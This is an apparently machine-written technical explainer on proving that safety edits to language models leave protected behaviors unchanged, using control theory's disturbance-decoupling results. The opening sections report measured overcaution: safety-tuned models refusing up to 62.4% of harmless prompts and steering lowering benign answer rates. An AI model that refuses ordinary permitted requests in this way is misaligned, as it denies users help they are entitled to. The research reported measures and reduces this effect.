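# Guaranteeing that a safety edit leaves specified model behaviors untouched

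## What an edit changes, and what it means to leave a behavior unchanged

A safety edit is a deliberate change to a trained AI model, made to alter a behavior that matters for safety. The usual example is changing a language model so that it refuses to help with a crime. The developer still wants the model to answer medical questions, write code and do arithmetic as it did before. A behavior that the edit must not change is called a protected behavior. Developers can test protected behaviors before and after an edit, but a guarantee is stronger than a test. It is a mathematical argument, based on the structure of the model and the form of the edit, that the behavior cannot change, or cannot change by more than a stated amount. Control engineers have a similar problem when they try to keep an outside disturbance from affecting a chosen output. For linear systems, the disturbance decoupling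 theorem gives the conditions under which this is possible. Language models are not linear, so guarantees for them vary in strength.

The side effects can be large. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) took three base models, which had learned only to predict text, and fine-tuned them on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They then counted refusals on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too much. The refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 59.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.4% to 36.0% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 17.2% to 62.4% for Qwen3-8B. Different training data can reduce this effect. When the training examples also contained reasoning that justified each safety decision, Gemma refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, while the success rate of harmful requests on another test fell from 72.1% to 7.9%. Llama, trained the same way,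 still refused 42.8% of the harmless prompts.

A safety edit can also weaken reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025), which named this effect, reports that training on a dataset of direct refusals lowered the accuracy of two reasoning models by about 15 points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports larger losses when the safety examples differed more from the model's own way of writing.

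### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, or layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, a list of d numbers, which starts as a stored vector for that token. Each layer computes a vector from the running vector and adds it back, so the running vector is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The vector that a layer computes for one token is an activation.

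If h is the activation that enters a block, the block does this:

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = a + FeedForward(Norm(a))

Attention is the only step in which one token's vector affects another's. It adds up vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. In the textbook version, the feed-forward step multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Norm (layer normalization) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset.

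After the last block, the model normalizes the final vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the computation runs again with that token appended.

Adding vectors and multiplying them by a matrix are linear operations, so the effects of separate changes add up. Normalization, the softmax inside attention and setting negative entries to zero are not linear, which makes proofs harder.

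### Kinds of edit

The most direct edit computes a change Δ and adds it once to a weight matrix W, giving W + Δ. Further training also changes weights, but through many small steps spread over many matrices, each chosen to improve a score on training examples. Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues use a simple form that replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with refusal and α sets the strength.

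Weight edits and steering are closely related. If an edit adds Δ to a weight matrix W, the matrix's output for an input vector k changes from Wk to Wk + Δk, so the edit amounts to steering with a vector Δk that depends on the input. Conversely, adding the same αv at every token is equivalent to changing the constant vector that a feed-forward layer adds to its output. A guarantee therefore requires knowing which vector is added to the residual stream, on which inputs, and what the remaining layers do to it.

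Simple steering adds the vector on every input, harmful or not. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a standard refusal vector in *OPIUM* (2026) cut the success rate of harmful requests from 32.50% to 14.06%, but also cut the rate of full answers to harmless requests from 56.29% to 38.36%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as the steering strength increased. Steering can also reduce general ability. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their fine-tuned Llama, its accuracy on 200 questions from the knowledge test MMLU fell from 35.5% to zero at α = 10, whereas Gemma's stayed roughly the same.

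### Directions that make no difference

An activation h with only two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a map, where the first entry is the distance east and the second is the distance north. Suppose the output to protect depends only on the east entry. The function that takes the activation to that output is called a readout. Here it is the matrix C = (1 0), so Ch is the east entry of h. Moving h due north or south does not change Ch. These changes form the north–south line through the origin, which is the null space of C, the set of vectors that C sends to zero. The line is a subspace because adding or scaling vectors on it always gives another vector on it.

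Suppose a proposed edit δ = (3, 2) moves three steps east and two north. A projector P onto the north–south line removes the east part and keeps the rest, so Pδ = (0, 2) and the readout does not change. The projected edit also loses whatever the three steps east were meant to achieve. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the formula for more dimensions as P = BBᵀ, where the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to keep.

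The same map works for protected inputs. If their activations all lie along the east axis, the directions orthogonal to them are again north and south. These directions make up the null space of the protected activations. If we replace a weight change Δ with ΔP, the projector P acts first and removes the east component of any input activation. A protected activation k has only an east component, so ΔPk = 0.

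Adding a protected activation that points northeast, however, leaves no direction orthogonal to all of them. In d dimensions, n linearly independent activations leave a null space of dimension d − n, so when n reaches d, the only weight change that vanishes on all of them is zero. Real residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, but many layers share them. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

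### Saying what must stay the same

A developer can specify a protected behavior as a list of inputs on which the model's outputs must not change. They can instead specify an output quantity that must not change on any input, such as the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", which determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If the last internal state is the vector after the final normalization, this difference is an exactly linear readout of that state, given by the unembedding row for "yes" minus the row for "no". A developer can combine the two approaches by protecting the difference only on certain prompts.

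The third way is an average over a distribution. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a method for safety training of reasoning models, define reasoning performance J(θ) as the average score that a model with weights θ earns on problems drawn from some distribution. Their safety tax is the drop J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if there was no drop, where θ₀ is the weights before safety training. An average is easy to measure, but it can hide losses on particular tasks. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 73.35 on five benchmarks before safety training and 73.84 after, so the tax is zero. Yet the model got worse at factual questions, with its MMLU score falling from 67.65 to 64.55, while gains in competition mathematics and coding made up the difference.

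"The same output" also needs a definition. If every logit is identical at every step, the distribution of texts the model can produce is identical too. A weaker requirement is that the top-scoring token stays the same. This holds when that token leads by a margin m and every logit changes by less than m/2. If it holds at every step, a model that always picks the top token will write the same text. If even one token changes, so does the input to every later step.

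Even an unedited model can fail a test that requires its behavior to stay exactly the same. Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma checkpoint twice with the same hardware, numerical precision and software version, always choosing the most likely token. The model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts on the first run but complied with them on the second. A few such switches after an edit are therefore not enough to show that the edit caused them.

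### Input-side and output-side guarantees

An input-side guarantee holds because the edit does nothing on protected inputs. An output-side guarantee holds because the edit's effect never reaches the protected output. In the notation of the map:

- Input side: ΔPk = 0 for every protected activation k.
- Output side: CPδ = 0 for every proposed change δ.

The first kind of guarantee still holds when the model has nonlinear layers. If the edit adds exactly zero at every token of a protected prompt, each later layer receives the same input as before and produces the same output. But a paraphrase of the prompt has different activations, and the guarantee covers them only if they happen to lie in the span of the protected ones. The condition also has to hold at every token, because attention carries a change at one token to the tokens after it. To protect a whole answer, the list of protected activations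 must therefore include those of the answer's own tokens.

The output-side equation contains no prompt, so it holds for all inputs, including ones nobody thought of. But it holds only at the point where C applies. If the change is made some layers earlier, the nonlinear steps in between can alter its direction. For steering, Huang similarly distinguishes checking locally that a linear readout has not moved from measuring, after the remaining layers have run, whether the model still answers ordinary questions.

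### The ladder of guarantees

Let D(x) be the change an edit makes to the protected output on input x. Guarantees about D(x) vary in strength. When a guarantee is only approximate, the change that remains is called leakage.

| Guarantee | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Exact for all inputs | D(x) = 0 for every x |
| Exact on listed inputs | D(x) = 0 for every x on the list |
| Exact to first order | For an edit of size η, D(x) has no term proportional to η, only terms in η² and higher |
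| Bounded | The size of D(x) is at most ε, for a stated ε and a stated set of inputs |
| Statistical | With stated confidence, D(x) exceeds ε on at most a stated share of inputs from a given distribution |

The claims are ordered by kind, not by usefulness. Preserving behavior exactly on ten prompts may be less useful to a developer than keeping changes within a small bound on everything users type.

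Sun and colleagues supply an example of the middle of the ladder, with the average J in place of a single output. Let r be the direction in weight space that raises the reasoning score fastest, and s the step that safety training calls for. If s · r is negative, the step lowers the reasoning score to first order, and the method removes the offending part:

s′ = s − (min(0, s · r) / ‖r‖²) r

On the map, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 2), the corrected step is (0, 2). If s were (3, 2), it would not change, because the constraint forbids only harm. The constraint is therefore a one-sided version of the first-order guarantee.

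What remains is curvature: over a step of finite length, the reasoning score need not follow its straight-line approximation. The total update at step t is s′ + βr, because the method trains on reasoning problems at the same time, with weight β. If L limits how fast the slope of J can change, the safety tax after all the steps is at most

(L/2) Σ η_t² ‖s′_t + βr_t‖²

where η_t is the learning rate at step t. This puts the result on the "bounded" rung, but only for someone who has a value for L. The proof assumes that a suitable L exists. In practice r also comes from a sample of problems, so the constraint protects the average on that sample and the full distribution only approximately.

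The measured benefit is modest. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.06 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 when trained with the projection and 90.60 without it. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it scored 33.73 with the projection and 32.53 without it. But the LiveCodeBench score was 39.76 before any safety training, and supervised fine-tuning alone lowered it to 34.94. The method starts with a fine-tuning stage of this kind, which the projection does not cover, so the guarantee does not apply to the whole edit.

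A statistical guarantee requires a fair sample but no access to the model's internals. If an edit leaves the model's behavior unchanged on 250 prompts drawn at random from the protected distribution, then with 95% confidence it changes behavior on fewer than about 1.2% of prompts in that distribution. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such samples would contain a change. Huang describes a more elaborate case, conformal factuality, which removes doubtful claims from a draft answer and uses calibration examples to decide how many to remove. Its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration and test examples but not with certainty for any one answer. The examples must also be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately writes unusual prompts.

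## A linear network: when disturbance decoupling gives an exact answer

Developers usually edit a model many layers before the point where a protected readout C applies, so an output-side guarantee has to account for how the layers in between change the edit's effect. Control engineers worked out how to do this for linear systems around 1970. Their systems have a state that changes over time, such as the temperatures in a chemical plant, and the engineer chooses controls that keep a disturbance from affecting one output.

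Basile and Marro (1969), in *Controlled and conditioned invariant subspaces in linear system theory*, introduced the subspaces used in the solution. Marro (2010), in *Motivations and Historical Perspective*, credits the disturbance problem itself to a separate Italian conference paper by Basile and Marro, also from 1969, and to a 1970 paper by W. M. Wonham and A. S. Morse, who developed the approach independently. Both pairs reduced the search for a suitable control law to testing whether one subspace contains another. If it does, a formula gives the controls; otherwise, no control law of the permitted kind works.

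### Layers as time steps

The theory carries over to a neural network if depth takes the place of time. Take a purely linear network with L layers, where layer k multiplies the state x_k by a matrix A_k:

x_{k+1} = A_k x_k, for k = 0, …, L − 1

y = C x_L

If the network has a residual stream, A_k is the identity plus the layer's own matrix. A transformer would have this form if its attention weights, normalization factors and set of active feed-forward neurons never changed. The state would then be the vectors of all tokens, stacked into one vector.

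A safety edit adds a vector Ed to the state that enters layer k. The columns of E are the directions in which the edit can move the state, and d holds the amounts, which can vary by input. Simple steering with αv is the case where E = v and d = α. The image of E, written Im E, is the set of all vectors of the form Ed.

Now run the network on the same input with and without the edit, and subtract. The input cancels, and so do any constant offsets in the layers. What remains is the deviation δ, which starts as Ed. Each later layer multiplies it by that layer's matrix, so the readout changes by C A_{L−1} ⋯ A_k E d. This is zero for every d if and only if

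C A_{L−1} ⋯ A_{k+1} A_k E = 0

A linear network that satisfies this equation has the strongest guarantee on the ladder.

The condition leaves a lot of freedom when C has few rows, because each row rules out at most one direction. If the state has 4,096 entries and C protects a single logit difference, at least 4,095 independent directions remain for the edit. If C protects every logit in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the only directions left are usually those that the later layers delete, so an edit along them would change nothing. A useful edit must also change some safety readout S, such as a refusal score, which is possible only if S A_{L−1} ⋯ A_k has a row that is not a linear combination of the rows of C A_{L−1} ⋯ A_k. For example, a refusal score that is a sum of protected quantities cannot change while they stay fixed.

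Researchers already treat layers as time steps in real language models, though for other purposes. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) approximate each transformer block by a matrix, computed at the average activations of a set of representative prompts, and follow only the final token's vector. To bring a feature such as toxicity to a target level, they choose steering vectors with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that trades tracking error against the size of the intervention. This trade-off makes errors small but not zero. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that much smaller linear models capture the local behavior of language models across depth increasingly well as the language models grow. The linear case is therefore a reasonable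 place to start.

### One matrix for every layer

A plant obeys the same physical law at every moment, so control engineers often work with a single matrix A. They also want the output undisturbed at all times, not only at the end, so the condition becomes C Aʲ E = 0 for every j ≥ 0. If the state has n entries, checking the powers up to n − 1 is enough, because Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem).

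This condition has a geometric form. A subspace V is A-invariant if A sends every vector in V to a vector in V, so a deviation that starts in V never leaves it. If V also lies inside the null space of C, written ker C, the deviation never appears in the readout. The sum of two such subspaces also has both properties, so there is a largest one. The edit does not affect the readout at any depth if and only if this largest subspace contains Im E.

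Engineers call the hidden directions that have no effect on a linear system's output its unobservable subspace. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) tests which hidden directions of a trained network are observable through its logits, to estimate how large a state the network needs. Directions that fail the test are natural candidates for an edit that should not disturb those logits.

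As a small example, let A have rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Each layer keeps the first entry of the state, adds the first entry to the second, and adds twice the second entry to the third. The protected readout is the third entry, so C = (0, 0, 1). The edit adds d to the first entry, so E = e₁, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the unit vectors along the three axes.

After one layer the deviation is (d, d, 0), and the readout is unchanged. After two layers it is (d, 2d, 2d), and the readout has shifted by 2d. After ten layers the shift is 90d. A developer who checked only the next layer would wrongly conclude that the edit was harmless. Any other nonzero deviation also changes the readout eventually. To leave the readout unchanged at every layer, a deviation must always have a zero third entry. This requires a zero second entry one layer earlier, and a zero first entry one layer before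 that. The largest A-invariant subspace of ker C therefore contains only the zero vector.

### Compensating edits

Developers do not have to stop at one edit. Suppose they can also add a correction Bu_k to the output of each layer, where the columns of B are the directions they are willing to use. If the safety edit can push at every layer, by an amount d_k, the deviation follows

δ_{k+1} = A δ_k + B u_k + E d_k

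A subspace V no longer has to be invariant under A alone. It only has to be controlled invariant, which Prattichizzo (2010), in *Controlled invariance and invariant zeros*, defines by the condition

AV ⊆ V + Im B

In words, whenever a layer moves a deviation out of V, some correction can bring it back. One fixed matrix F can supply all of these corrections. For each basis vector v of V, Av equals a vector in V plus Bw for some w, and we define Fv = −w. Then (A + BF)v lies in V, so the rule u = Fδ keeps every deviation that starts in V inside V. Control theorists call such an F a friend of V.

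The sum of two controlled invariant subspaces is controlled invariant as well, although their intersection need not be. The null space of C therefore contains a largest controlled invariant subspace, V*. A short recursion computes it:

V_0 = ker C

V_{i+1} = ker C ∩ A⁻¹(V_i + Im B)

Here A⁻¹(·) means the set of vectors that A sends into the subspace in brackets, so the formula works even if A has no inverse. V_0 contains the deviations that are invisible now. V_1 contains those that a correction can keep invisible for one more layer, V_2 contains those that corrections can keep invisible for two more layers, and so on. Each subspace lies inside the previous one, so at every step either the dimension falls or the recursion has finished. With B = 0, the recursion gives the unobservable subspace.

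The disturbance decoupling theorem follows: some feedback rule u = Fδ makes the readout independent of the edit at every depth if and only if

Im E ⊆ V*

To show that the condition is sufficient, take a friend F of V*. Every push Ed_k lies in V* by the condition, A + BF keeps it there, and C sends everything in V* to zero. To show that it is also necessary, suppose that some F works. The deviations that edits can produce under that F form a subspace that contains Im E. A + BF maps this subspace into itself, so it is controlled invariant. It also lies inside ker C, since otherwise some edit would reach the readout. V* is the largest controlled invariant subspace inside ker C, so it contains this subspace and therefore Im E.

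We now return to the example and allow corrections to the second entry, so B = e₂. V_0 is the set of vectors with a zero third entry. A vector in V_0 stays there after one more layer only if twice its second entry is zero, because adding a multiple of e₂ to the layer's output doesn't change the third entry. V_1 is therefore the line through e₁. A sends e₁ to e₁ + e₂, and a correction of −e₂ brings it back to the line, so the recursion stops with V* equal to that line. V* contains the edit direction, so decoupling is possible. For a single push of size d before the first layer, the correction is u = −d at every layer.

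| Layers passed | Deviation without correction | Readout shift | Deviation with u = −d | Readout shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (d, 0, 0) | 0 | (d, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (d, d, 0) | 0 | (d, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (d, 2d, 2d) | 2d | (d, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (d, 3d, 6d) | 6d | (d, 0, 0) | 0 |

The edit still does something. If a safety readout S = (1, 0, 0) measures refusal, it rises by d at every depth.

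The theorem puts no limit on how large the invisible deviation becomes. In this example each layer multiplies it by 1, and no choice of F can change that factor, because −1 is the only feedback coefficient that keeps the deviation on the line. Such fixed factors are common, and *On the well-posedness in the solution of the disturbance decoupling* (2018) calls them the fixed poles of the decoupling problem. If one of them were 2, the invisible deviation would double at every layer. In a plant that runs indefinitely this is an instability, and Prattichizzo's lecture treats stability as a separate requirement. In a network the growth ends at the last layer, but over 50 layers the deviation would still grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

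### When the editor knows the edit

Feedback can respond to a disturbance only after it has entered the state. A developer knows the edit in advance, so a correction can act at the same layer. Marro and Ntogramatzidis (2005), in *A Feedforward Compensation Scheme for Perfect Decoupling of Measurable Input Functions*, study disturbances that a controller can measure. They credit the condition for this case to a 1974 paper by S. P. Bhattacharyya:

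Im E ⊆ V* + Im B

Part of the edit may now point outside V*, as long as a correction can cancel that part immediately. In the example, V* + Im B contains every vector with a zero third entry. If the edit direction is e₁ + e₂, the developer cancels the e₂ part and keeps the e₁ part. This is similar to applying a projector.

If the edit direction is e₂, the correction cancels the whole edit, and the condition holds only for that reason. When corrections can point in any direction, as in the steering method of Skifstad and colleagues, where B is the identity matrix, every edit satisfies the measured-disturbance condition because a correction can always erase it. The condition is therefore informative only if B limits the directions of correction, or if the developer also checks that the safety readout S still changes.

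Another problem with applying the theorem to model editing is that the feedback itself can change the protected behavior. Engineers normally apply feedback to the whole state, u = Fx, so that the output stops depending on the disturbance. They don't mind if this also changes how the plant behaves when there is no disturbance, but a developer does. Suppose the input to the example network is (3, 1, 0). After two layers, the original readout is 10. If the developer applies the example's feedback rule to the whole state, u = −x₁, the readout is 4 whatever the size of the edit, even for d = 0.

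The correction must therefore act only on the deviation, u = Fδ. One way to obtain δ would be to run the unedited model alongside the edited one and subtract their states. Marro and Ntogramatzidis use a compensator whose only input is the disturbance, which is cheaper. It has a small internal state z that tracks where the deviation is within the invisible subspace. For the example it reduces to a running total:

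z_{k+1} = z_k + d_k

u_k = −z_k

Because z starts at zero, a single push of size d makes z equal to d from then on, and the compensator adds −d to the second entry at each layer. If there is no edit, every correction is zero and the model behaves as before.

A network differs from a plant in one more way, and this one helps. The protected readout applies only after the last layer, so an edit may disturb the third entry halfway through as long as the disturbance is gone at the end. For a fixed depth, the exact test runs backward from the output:

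W_L = ker C

W_k = A_k⁻¹(W_{k+1} + Im B_k)

This recursion drops the intersection with ker C at the earlier layers and allows each layer its own matrices. If the edit enters before layer k, corrections can remove its effect on the final readout if and only if Im E ⊆ W_k. In the example, W_k is the whole space when at least two layers remain, so corrections can keep a push in any direction from affecting the final readout. With three layers, a single correction of −3d to the second entry just before the last layer is enough. It changes the deviation from (d, 2d, 2d) to (d, −d, 2d), which the last layer turns into (d, 0, 0).

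This late correction depends on the exact weights of all the layers involved, and it protects the readout at only one depth. The V* condition is harder to satisfy, but meeting it keeps the deviation out of the readout direction at every layer, so adding or removing identical layers does not undo the protection.

### Weight edits

A weight edit Δ adds a vector Δx that depends on the state x. The output-side condition still covers this case because it holds for every amount d. But a weight edit can also have an input-side guarantee, and allowing either kind of guarantee permits more edits than allowing only one.

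Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, count this room for networks and a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a layer has n_in inputs (including a constant 1 for the bias) and n_out outputs. Let r be the dimension of the space that its input vectors span, and s the number of independent directions in its output that the later layers pass on to the network's outputs. In a linear network, the weight changes to this layer that leave the outputs unchanged form a subspace of dimension

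n_out(n_in − r) + r(n_out − s)

The first term counts the changes with an input-side guarantee, and the second counts what output-side guarantees add. The sum simplifies to n_out n_in − rs, so each pairing of an input direction with an output direction removes one dimension from the space of allowed changes. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. If r = 60 and s = 10, then 9,400 independent changes leave the network's outputs on those inputs the same. Lanzillotta and Hofmann prove that a linear network has no others. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative entries to zero, can have more, because different inputs use different neurons.

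Edits to several layers need to be checked together, because edits that are harmless individually can change protected behavior when combined. Suppose we take two layers of the example network and protect only inputs whose first entry is zero. One edit makes the first layer also copy the second entry into the first. Alone, this edit leaves the readout unchanged, because a deviation along e₁ does not reach the readout within one layer. Another edit makes the second layer also copy the first entry into the third. Alone, this edit has no effect on protected inputs, because their first entry is zero. With both edits, the readout shifts by x₂, because the first edit copies x₂ into the first entry and the second edit copies it from there into the third.

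The problem arises when an edit with an input-side guarantee comes after an edit with an output-side guarantee. Edits combine safely if they all have input-side guarantees, because none of them acts on a protected input. They also combine safely if they all have output-side guarantees, because each one stays invisible whatever the others do to its input.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann give an exact test for combinations of edits in a network whose activation slopes stay fixed. The test moves through the layers from input to output, tracking every change that earlier edits could have made to the state, and checks each new edit against those changes as well as the original activations. In networks with 64 neurons per layer trained on handwritten digits, all the single-layer subspaces were compatible. When they trained on only 1,000 images, the single-layer dimensions added up to 13,034, but that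 combination was not valid. Building a valid combination from the input upward gave 6,719 dimensions, and building from the output downward gave 7,999.

### Blocking every path

Lebon and Altafini (2025), in *Geometric Control Theory Over Networks*, study a version of the decoupling problem that doesn't require computing subspaces. They assume that each disturbance, control and protected target acts on a single node of a network, such as a station in a power grid. The network has an arrow from node i to node j whenever the entry in row j, column i of A is not zero. Sets of nodes can then replace subspaces. A set of nodes is invariant if no arrow leaves it, and controlled invariant if every arrow that leaves it lands on a control node.

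The recursion for V* becomes a procedure that starts with every node except the targets. It repeatedly deletes any node that has an arrow to a non-control node outside the current set, until nothing changes. If all the disturbance nodes remain, feedback can decouple the targets from them. Lebon and Altafini prove that this happens exactly when every path from a disturbance to a target passes through a control node.

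The three-entry example is the chain 1 → 2 → 3, with an arrow from each node to itself. A control at node 2 blocks the only route from the edit to the readout. Lebon and Altafini's feedback cancels all the arrows into the control nodes. Applied to the deviation, it gives u = −(δ₁ + δ₂), which is again −d because δ₂ stays at zero.

The path condition also gives a way to find the fewest control nodes. Lebon and Altafini split each node into an entry and an exit, joined by a link with capacity 1, and give the original arrows unlimited capacity. The links inside disturbance nodes also get unlimited capacity, so that disturbance nodes cannot become controls. A standard algorithm then computes the maximum flow from the disturbances to the targets. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this flow equals the size of the smallest set of links that cuts every path, and those links mark the control nodes.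 The computation takes polynomial time. In one of their examples, with seven nodes, two disturbances and two targets, one control node is enough.

Blocking every path is sufficient for decoupling but not necessary. Suppose a disturbance at node 1 reaches node 4 by two routes, one through node 2 and one through node 3. Every arrow has weight 1 except the two into node 4, which have weights 2 and −2. The two effects cancel at node 4, so the readout doesn't move and no control is necessary. The subspace condition holds here without any control, since e₁ and e₂ + e₃ span an A-invariant subspace inside ker C. The path condition still requires at least one control node, because both routes are open. However, the path condition depends only on which weights are zero, so it would still hold after the nonzero weights were retrained, although the corrections would need recalculating.

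State feedback also assumes that the controller can read every node. If it can read only some of them, the path condition becomes stricter, and each path must contain a readable node followed immediately by a control node. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for the Minimal Input/Output Node Cardinality Disturbance Decoupling Problem* (Lebon, de Vlas and colleagues, 2026) shows how to minimize the total number of readable and control nodes, again with a minimum cut. A developer who has the model's weights can read every activation, so in model editing the main benefit of reading fewer nodes is to save computation.

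The larger obstacle for language models is that they are densely connected. If each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the smallest set that blocks every path is either an entire layer or all the protected outputs. Controlling the protected outputs directly amounts to overwriting them with their old values. Path blocking would be more useful on a sparse diagram of a model's components, but the guarantee could fail if the diagram omitted even one connection.

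Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, also looks for a small set of places to intervene, but accepts approximate answers. The method uses a linear approximation to choose a few sites and directions from a library of candidates inside the model, adjusts their strengths together, and then runs the original nonlinear model. It certifies an intervention if the error on the target behavior, the average change on a separate list of prompts, and the average squared size of the intervention all stay within chosen tolerances. The certificate applies only to the listed prompts and limits only the average change.

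### Why exact subspaces are fragile

Lebon and Altafini turned to sets of nodes partly because small numerical errors can have large effects on sums and intersections of subspaces and on tests of invariance. In the three-entry example, replacing the zero at the start of A's third row with a small number ε makes each layer add ε times the first entry directly to the third. The subspace V* is then the line through (1, −ε/2, 0), which no longer contains the edit direction e₁, so decoupling by feedback becomes impossible, even if ε is 10⁻¹². Yet if the developer keeps the old correction, the readout moves by only εd per layer.

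Knowing the edit in advance helps here because e₁ is in V* + Im B, which is still the set of vectors with a zero third entry. The developer adds −εd/2 to the second entry when the edit enters and −d at each layer afterwards, which leaves the readout exactly unchanged.

In practice, computing the invisible subspace requires a threshold below which numbers count as zero. Lanzillotta and Hofmann, for example, ignore singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions) smaller than 10⁻⁹ in relative terms. With a different threshold, the same network can appear to have a larger or smaller invisible subspace. A developer who relies on such a subspace should therefore calculate C A_{L−1} ⋯ A_k E directly and report its size as leakage. Control theory also has a relaxed version of the problem, called almost disturbance decoupling, in which the effect on the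 output only has to be as small as the engineer wishes.

According to Marro, the main criticism of the geometric approach is that engineers cannot implement its exact solutions because they do not know the plant's parameters exactly. This criticism hardly applies to a linear network, because the developer can read every weight. The developer can also read every weight in a nonlinear network, but the matrix that carries a small deviation through a layer changes with the input.

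## Nonlinear layers: why an exact linear guarantee fails downstream

A nonlinear layer transforms a small deviation by its Jacobian A(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. Because A(x) depends on the activation x, directions that hide an edit on one prompt may not hide it on another. The edit also changes the activation, and therefore the Jacobians on which the guarantee relies.

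Suppose a model divides a three-entry activation x by its length, and the protected readout is the first entry of the result, y = x₁/‖x‖. Stretching the activation or rotating it around the first axis does not change y. At x = (3, 4, 0), a small step along (3, 4, 0), (0, 0, 1) or any combination of them therefore leaves y unchanged to first order. At x = (3, 0, 4), the same is true of (3, 0, 4), (0, 1, 0) and their combinations. Most activations have a plane of such directions, but no single direction has this property at every activation.

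### Subspaces that vary with the state

Control theorists call a rule that attaches a subspace to each state a distribution, which has nothing to do with probability. Around 1980, several researchers used distributions to extend disturbance decoupling to nonlinear systems. The main works are Isidori, Krener and colleagues (1981), in *Nonlinear decoupling via feedback*, Nijmeijer (1980), in *Controlled invariance for affine control systems*, and a paper by R. M. Hirschorn from the same period. Huijberts (1994), in *Dynamic feedback in nonlinear synthesis problems*, summarizes the theory for systems of the form

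dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)q

y = h(x)

where u is the control and q is the disturbance. The columns of g(x) and p(x) play the roles of B and E in the linear theory, but they can change with the state. Each column is a vector field, a rule that attaches a vector to each state, and so is f.

The nonlinear version of the invariance condition AV ⊆ V uses the Lie bracket of two vector fields σ and τ:

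[σ, τ] = (∂τ/∂x)σ − (∂σ/∂x)τ

The bracket [σ, τ] measures whether the order of two movements matters. If we follow σ for a short time s, then τ, then σ backward and τ backward, we end up displaced from the start by about s²[σ, τ]. With σ = (1, 0, 0) and τ = (0, 1, x₁), the four moves take us from the origin to (s, 0, 0), (s, s, s²), (0, s, s²) and finally (0, 0, s²). The bracket is (0, 0, 1), which is not a linear combination of σ and τ at any state.

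A distribution is invariant if, for every vector field τ in it, the Lie brackets of f and of each column of g with τ are also in it. If f(x) = Ax and τ is a constant vector v, the bracket of f with τ is −Av, so for a linear system this is the usual condition AV ⊆ V.

A distribution is involutive if the bracket of any two of its vector fields also belongs to it. The pair σ and τ above fails this test. By Frobenius' theorem, a distribution of constant dimension is involutive exactly when its subspaces fit together locally into surfaces, called leaves, with each subspace tangent to the leaf through its state. In the normalization example, the leaves are cones around the first axis, and y is constant on each cone.

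In decoupling, a disturbance may push the state along its leaf without changing the readout, which is constant on each leaf. Nijmeijer explains that, with suitably chosen controls, two states that start on the same leaf share a leaf at every later time. Locally, we can choose coordinates that split the state into a hidden part, whose motion may depend on everything, and a visible part, whose motion depends only on the visible part itself.

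Without feedback, the disturbance has no effect on y exactly when some invariant distribution contains every column of p and only directions in which h does not change. With feedback, the brackets may leave the distribution as long as the controls can cancel the part that leaves, just as AV ⊆ V + Im B replaced AV ⊆ V in the linear case. The largest suitable distribution, Δ*, plays the role of V*. Under conditions on dimension, feedback can decouple y from the disturbance near each state if and only if Δ* contains the columns of p.

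Hirschorn's version of this result required the brackets of the control columns to stay inside the distribution. That condition could hold for one choice of control columns and fail for an equivalent one. Nijmeijer removed this dependence by proving that a suitable choice exists locally whenever the brackets stay within the distribution plus the control directions. The new columns may depend on the state, and Nijmeijer's proof involves solving partial differential equations to find them. Huijberts describes a later algorithm by A. J. Krener that avoids this step.

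These results are weaker than the linear theorem because they are local. Corrections that work near different states may not combine into one that works everywhere. The distributions must also have constant dimension, and this condition can fail in simple cases. At (3, 0, 0) in the normalization example, the derivative of y is zero in every direction, so the plane of invisible directions becomes the whole space. A developer who computes derivatives only at that state would wrongly conclude that every edit is safe.

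Huijberts also shows that feedback with memory can decouple some nonlinear systems that memoryless feedback cannot, whereas in linear systems memory never helps. In another of his examples, the theorem rules out protecting both outputs with any feedback that keeps the controls usable. Setting the control permanently to zero does protect both, but then nobody can control the system. Similarly, an edit that protects a behavior by switching off a component gives up the use of that component.

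### From continuous time to layers

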